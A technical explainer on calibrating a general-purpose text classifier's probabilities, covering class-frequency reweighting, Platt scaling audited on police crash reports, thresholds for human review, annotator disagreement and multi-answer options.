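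The correction multiplies each probability by the class's new share divided by its old share, then divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives 0.20 × 4 = 0.80, 0.70 × 2/3 = 0.47 and 0.10 × 2/3 = 0.07, which become 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The predicted class changes to complaint. Temperature scaling could not have made this correction, because it never changes which class has the highest probability. The correction is equivalent to adding log(new share / old share) to each class's logit.

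Reweighting assumes that the messages within each class are of the same kind as before. An outage may break this assumption, because the new complaints are mostly about the outage and the model may classify them more or less accurately than the old ones.

The bank can estimate the new shares without labels if the original probabilities were calibrated:

1. Start with the old shares as a guess.
2. Reweight the probabilities of all the new messages using the guess.
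3. Average the reweighted probabilities for each class, and use the averages as the next guess.
4. Repeat until the guess stops changing.

A model that was never trained on the task has no old shares to start from, so Iqbal and colleagues use the average of its probabilities on earlier, unlabelled data. This average can differ a lot from the true shares. On sentences from financial news, Jev gave "neutral" an average probability of 41.0 per cent, although 59.5 per cent of the sentences were neutral. Starting from the true shares made calibration worse on this data set, because Jev's low average then looks like a drop in the share of neutral sentences, and the procedure lowers the probability of "neutral" further.

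Iqbal and colleagues simulated changes in class frequencies by resampling five labelled test sets. The largest errors were on HateXplain, a set of posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Jev's ECE there was 0.279 on the original test set and averaged 0.271 after the changes. Reweighting without labels lowered that average to 0.254. Fitting a temperature and class offsets on labelled data before reweighting lowered it to 0.071, because most of the error was present before the frequencies changed and could only be removed using labels.

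Averaged over 2,000 simulated changes, Jev's ECE grew by at most one percentage point more than that of DeBERTa, a classifier trained on each task. But on HateXplain this difference had a standard deviation of 7.4 points across changes. A bank faces only one change, which could do much more harm than the average.

### One model for many users

Molas (2026) argued in *Jev can't be calibrated* that a general classifier can't be calibrated for every user. Two companies may define spam in the same way but receive different mixes of email. Jev gives both companies the same probability for the same input and prompt, so it may be calibrated for one and not the other.

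The argument is sound, but the size of the error depends on how informative the text is. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an email is spam after reading it equal the odds before reading it, multiplied by how many times more likely its text is in spam than in other email.

| How many times likelier the text is in spam | Probability of spam if 10% of email is spam | If 40% is spam |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
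| 30 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

One probability is good enough for both companies in the last row, but none is good enough for both in the first row. This may partly explain why Jev had an ECE of only 0.003 on language identification, where the text nearly always determines the answer.

A company can also state in the prompt how common spam is in its email. The two companies then send different inputs, so Molas's argument no longer applies. But the model has to use that information correctly, and Jev's answers about coins and dice suggest that it may not.

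Molas still considers Jev useful for people without training data, because its probabilities rank examples well. He advises fitting Platt scaling on a few hundred of one's own labelled examples.

### An audit on police crash reports

*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) tested this kind of correction on Texas police officers' written accounts of road crashes. Jev answered 27 questions about each of 195,857 accounts, such as whether a driver had fallen asleep or used a phone. The audit covered the 16 yes/no questions.

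Three coders labelled 400 of the accounts. They saw the question wording used for Jev, but not Jev's probabilities, the official crash record or each other's answers. Their task was to label what the account stated, even if something else seemed more likely to have happened. Most of Jev's probabilities are close to 0, so Rafe and Das chose accounts from across the whole range and weighted the results to represent a random sample. At least two coders judged each case. After Rafe and Das dropped 49 cases that the coders disagreed on or found unclear, 2,416 judgments remained.

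Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 4.8 per cent, but the correct answer was "yes" in 2.7 per cent of cases. The ECE, computed here from the probability of "yes", was 0.0231, only a little below the 0.027 that a model would get by always giving "yes" a probability of 0.

Platt scaling lowered the ECE by a factor of 3.3, to 0.0069. Rafe and Das fitted it on half of the accounts and measured the result on the other half, over 50 random splits. Eleven of the questions had at least 20 "yes" labels, enough for a separate correction. The ECE fell for ten of these and rose from 0.032 to 0.034 for the question about vehicle defects. Labelling took each coder about 3.4 hours.

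#### Too high on average but not extreme enough

Platt scaling fits a straight line to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). On all the judgments, the line was

corrected log-odds = −0.82 + 1.63 × Jev's log-odds.

A calibrated model would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The table shows what the fitted line implies.

| Jev's probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.05 | 0.004 |
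| 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 |

The negative intercept lowers every probability, while a slope above 1 moves probabilities away from 0.5. The slope has the larger effect above 0.79, so Jev's probabilities were too low there and too high below it. The great majority of answers are below 0.79, so adding up Jev's probabilities would overstate how many accounts mention each factor by about 80 per cent. Temperature scaling changes only the slope and leaves 0.50 unchanged, so it could not have corrected this.

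#### Two conventional language models

Rafe and Das also asked two frontier language models to write a probability for each of the same cases. In the table, F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds.

| Model | F1 | ECE | Brier score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.908 | 0.0231 | 0.0045 | 1.63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.967 | 0.0282 | 0.0025 | 2.55 |
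| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.885 | 0.0027 | 0.0056 | 0.98 |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate and had the best Brier score but the worst ECE. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated but missed 19 per cent of the true "yes" cases. Someone who can recalibrate would probably prefer Claude, because poor calibration is easier to correct than missed cases. The comparison with Jev is slightly uneven because the other two models could reason before answering and saw 20 accounts at a time.

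#### What carries over to many classes

The audit's figures don't apply directly to a choice among many classes, because they describe the probability of rare events, whereas the usual multiclass ECE describes confidence in the predicted class. Molas also cites an experiment in which, on the same problem, Jev's yes/no answers were much better calibrated than its choices from a list.

The method carries over to a single intent. A bank can treat "compromised card" as a yes/no question, compare the average probability assigned to that intent with the share of messages that belong to it, and fit an intercept and a slope. Doing this for every intent on a long list would take too many labels, as with other class-specific corrections.

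### Rare events and rounding

Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and the lowest it returned in 2.4 million yes/no answers about the crash accounts was 0.01. If only 0.4 per cent of accounts mention a factor, Jev's average probability for that factor is still at least 0.01, so the ECE is at least 0.006 however well Jev separates the accounts that mention the factor from those that don't.

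Rafe and Das prove a general version of this. If the smallest positive output is δ, a share w of the outputs is exactly 0, and the event has a frequency of r, then

ECE ≥ δ(1 − w) − r.

The average output is at least δ(1 − w), and the ECE is at least the difference between the average output and the frequency.

The effect was largest for the question about pregnancy. Jev gave "yes" a probability above 0.5 for 0.12 per cent of the accounts, but its average probability for "yes" was 1.18 per cent, and 80 per cent of that average came from accounts that received 0.01. Recalibration can remove the floor by replacing 0.01 with a smaller number, but it can't recover differences between the accounts that received 0.01.

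When Jev chooses from a list, it does return zeros, so it can instead underestimate the probability of rare classes. An intent that is correct for 0.4 per cent of a certain kind of message may get a probability of 0 every time.

### Setting a threshold for human review

When a class is rare, the overall error rate is a poor basis for deciding how much a person should check. If 2.7 per cent of the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "no" meets a 5 per cent error target without any review. Rafe and Das instead measure precision among the cases the model flags.

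Suppose a bank wants at least 90 per cent of its automatic card blocks to be justified. It randomly samples 200 messages for which the model gave "compromised card" a probability above 0.5, and has staff label them.

| Probability | Messages | Correct | Precision if the bank accepts this range and all higher ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95–1.00 | 80 | 78 | 97.5% |
| 0.85–0.95 | 50 | 43 | 93.1% |
| 0.70–0.85 | 40 | 26 | 86.5% |
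| 0.50–0.70 | 30 | 12 | 79.5% |

The lowest threshold that meets the target is 0.85. The bank can then block 65 per cent of the flagged cards automatically and have staff read the messages for the other 35 per cent. However, only 86 per cent of the messages with probabilities between 0.85 and 0.95 are classified correctly. If the bank wants 90 per cent precision in each range, the threshold has to be 0.95.

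The bank should check the threshold on new labels, because picking the best of several thresholds makes the precision look too high. If 118 of 131 accepted messages in a new sample are correct, the precision is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 84 to 94 per cent. If the bank needs to be sure that the precision is at least 90 per cent, it would have to label more messages or raise the threshold.

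In the crash audit, people would have had to read only 0.8 per cent of the flagged cases to reach 90 per cent precision across all questions combined. For individual questions, the share ranged from zero to 72 per cent and was highest for driving the wrong way. A single threshold for all classes can therefore leave the worst ones almost unchecked.

Precision also doesn't measure missed cases. When Jev flagged a vehicle defect it was right 96 per cent of the time, but it found only 54 per cent of the accounts that mentioned one. Estimating the share of cases missed requires labelling some messages that the model did not flag.

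#### When to measure again

The threshold and the recalibration need checking when the model version, prompt, list of options or class frequencies change. A provider may update an online model without notice, so Rafe and Das recorded the version that Jev's service returned with every answer.

A change in each class's average probability or in the share of messages above the threshold can give an early warning without labels. Individual probabilities vary somewhat even when nothing has changed. Iqbal and colleagues ran the same 500 items from each data set through Jev four times. Depending on the data set, 19 to 87 per cent of the items got identical probabilities in all four runs, and probabilities differed by up to 0.29. The ECE changed by at most 0.012.

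The model can become miscalibrated even if the averages stay stable, because customers may start to mean something different by similar words. Labelling 100 random messages a month would measure accuracy to within about 8 percentage points, which is enough to notice a serious change.

### When annotators disagree

Suppose 100 annotators label each of ten ambiguous messages, and for every message 60 choose "pending transfer" and 40 choose "transfer timing". If the majority answer becomes the official label, all ten messages are labelled "pending transfer". A model that gives this class a probability of 1 is then perfectly calibrated on these messages, and one that gives it 0.6 is underconfident by 40 percentage points. If calibration is instead measured against the distribution of the annotators' answers, the model that gives 0.6 is perfectly calibrated and the one that gives 1 is overconfident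 by 40 percentage points.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, July 2026) compared these two targets on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Each pair has 100 human judgments on whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the spread of the annotators' answers. For three older language models with 66 to 340 million parameters, the second temperature was about 2.2 to 3.5 times as high as the first.

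Using the first temperature instead of the second raised the Brier score against the annotators' answers by 0.045 to 0.134, averaging 0.079. For images of everyday objects, where people rarely disagree, the average increase was 0.003. The two targets conflicted for DistilBERT on one part of ChaosNLI, where the second temperature improved the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.140 but raised the ECE against the majority label from 0.091 to 0.130.

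But disagreement may not explain the whole difference, because Dogah fitted the first temperature on a separate validation set and the second on ChaosNLI itself. In the other five combinations of model and data, the second temperature also lowered the ECE against the majority label, so it probably suited these unusually ambiguous sentences better for either target. The models' accuracy was also only 50 to 53 per cent on the other part of ChaosNLI.

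Matching the annotators' answers is the wrong aim if each case has one true answer and the annotators sometimes get it wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* studies this problem for two classes. Suppose an annotator says "yes" to 84 per cent of true "yes" cases and to 8 per cent of true "no" cases. In a group where 90 per cent of the cases are truly "yes", the annotator says "yes" to 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.08, or 76 per cent. A calibrated model would predict 90 per cent for this group, so it would look overconfident against the annotator's labels, as with the unreliable labels in the Emotion data set. Labelling more cases would not remove this bias.

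If the annotator's error rates are known, the true share is (0.764 − 0.08) / (0.84 − 0.08) = 0.90. The study also estimates unknown error rates from several annotators' answers, assuming their errors are independent. On income data with simulated annotators, fitting a temperature to the raw answers raised the ECE against the true labels from 0.066 to 0.122. Correcting for the annotators' errors before fitting the temperature lowered the ECE to 0.030.

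Whether a bank should use a single label or the spread of annotators' answers as the target depends on whether more information would settle what the customer meant. If the account history shows which transfer the customer means, disagreement between annotators is error. The spread is a better target when the message itself fits two intents equally well.

### When several options are correct

Some messages belong to more than one class, such as one from a customer whose card was stolen and who was also charged twice. The probabilities of the options in a list add up to one, so two correct options can't both be above 0.5.

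*When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, the October 2026 study that offered models five identical copies of an option, also tested lists with two or more different correct options. One question asked which of two tennis players was older, and two of the ten passages gave their dates of birth. Both were needed to answer the question, but Jev gave them probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07. Across three decision models and three data sets, the average gap in probability between the highest and lowest correct options was 55 to 74 percentage points.

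This makes it hard to pick out all the correct options with a threshold. TypeSafe's documentation uses an example threshold of 0.25, but the best thresholds in the study were between 0.02 and 0.08. Even those selected exactly the right options for only 34 to 64 per cent of the lists.

In the study, removing the leading correct option and asking again raised the average probability of the next correct option from 0.11–0.19 to 0.53–0.71. A user could therefore find several correct options by repeating this, but it would be hard to know when to stop, because Jev and Liquid AI's d1 also answer with fairly high confidence when no correct option is left.

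Asking a separate yes/no question about each option allows several probabilities to be high at once. In the study, however, this method selected the exact set less often than the list did in eight of nine combinations of model and data set. The best threshold ranged from 0.05 to 0.63, so a bank that uses this method has to choose its threshold using its own labelled messages.
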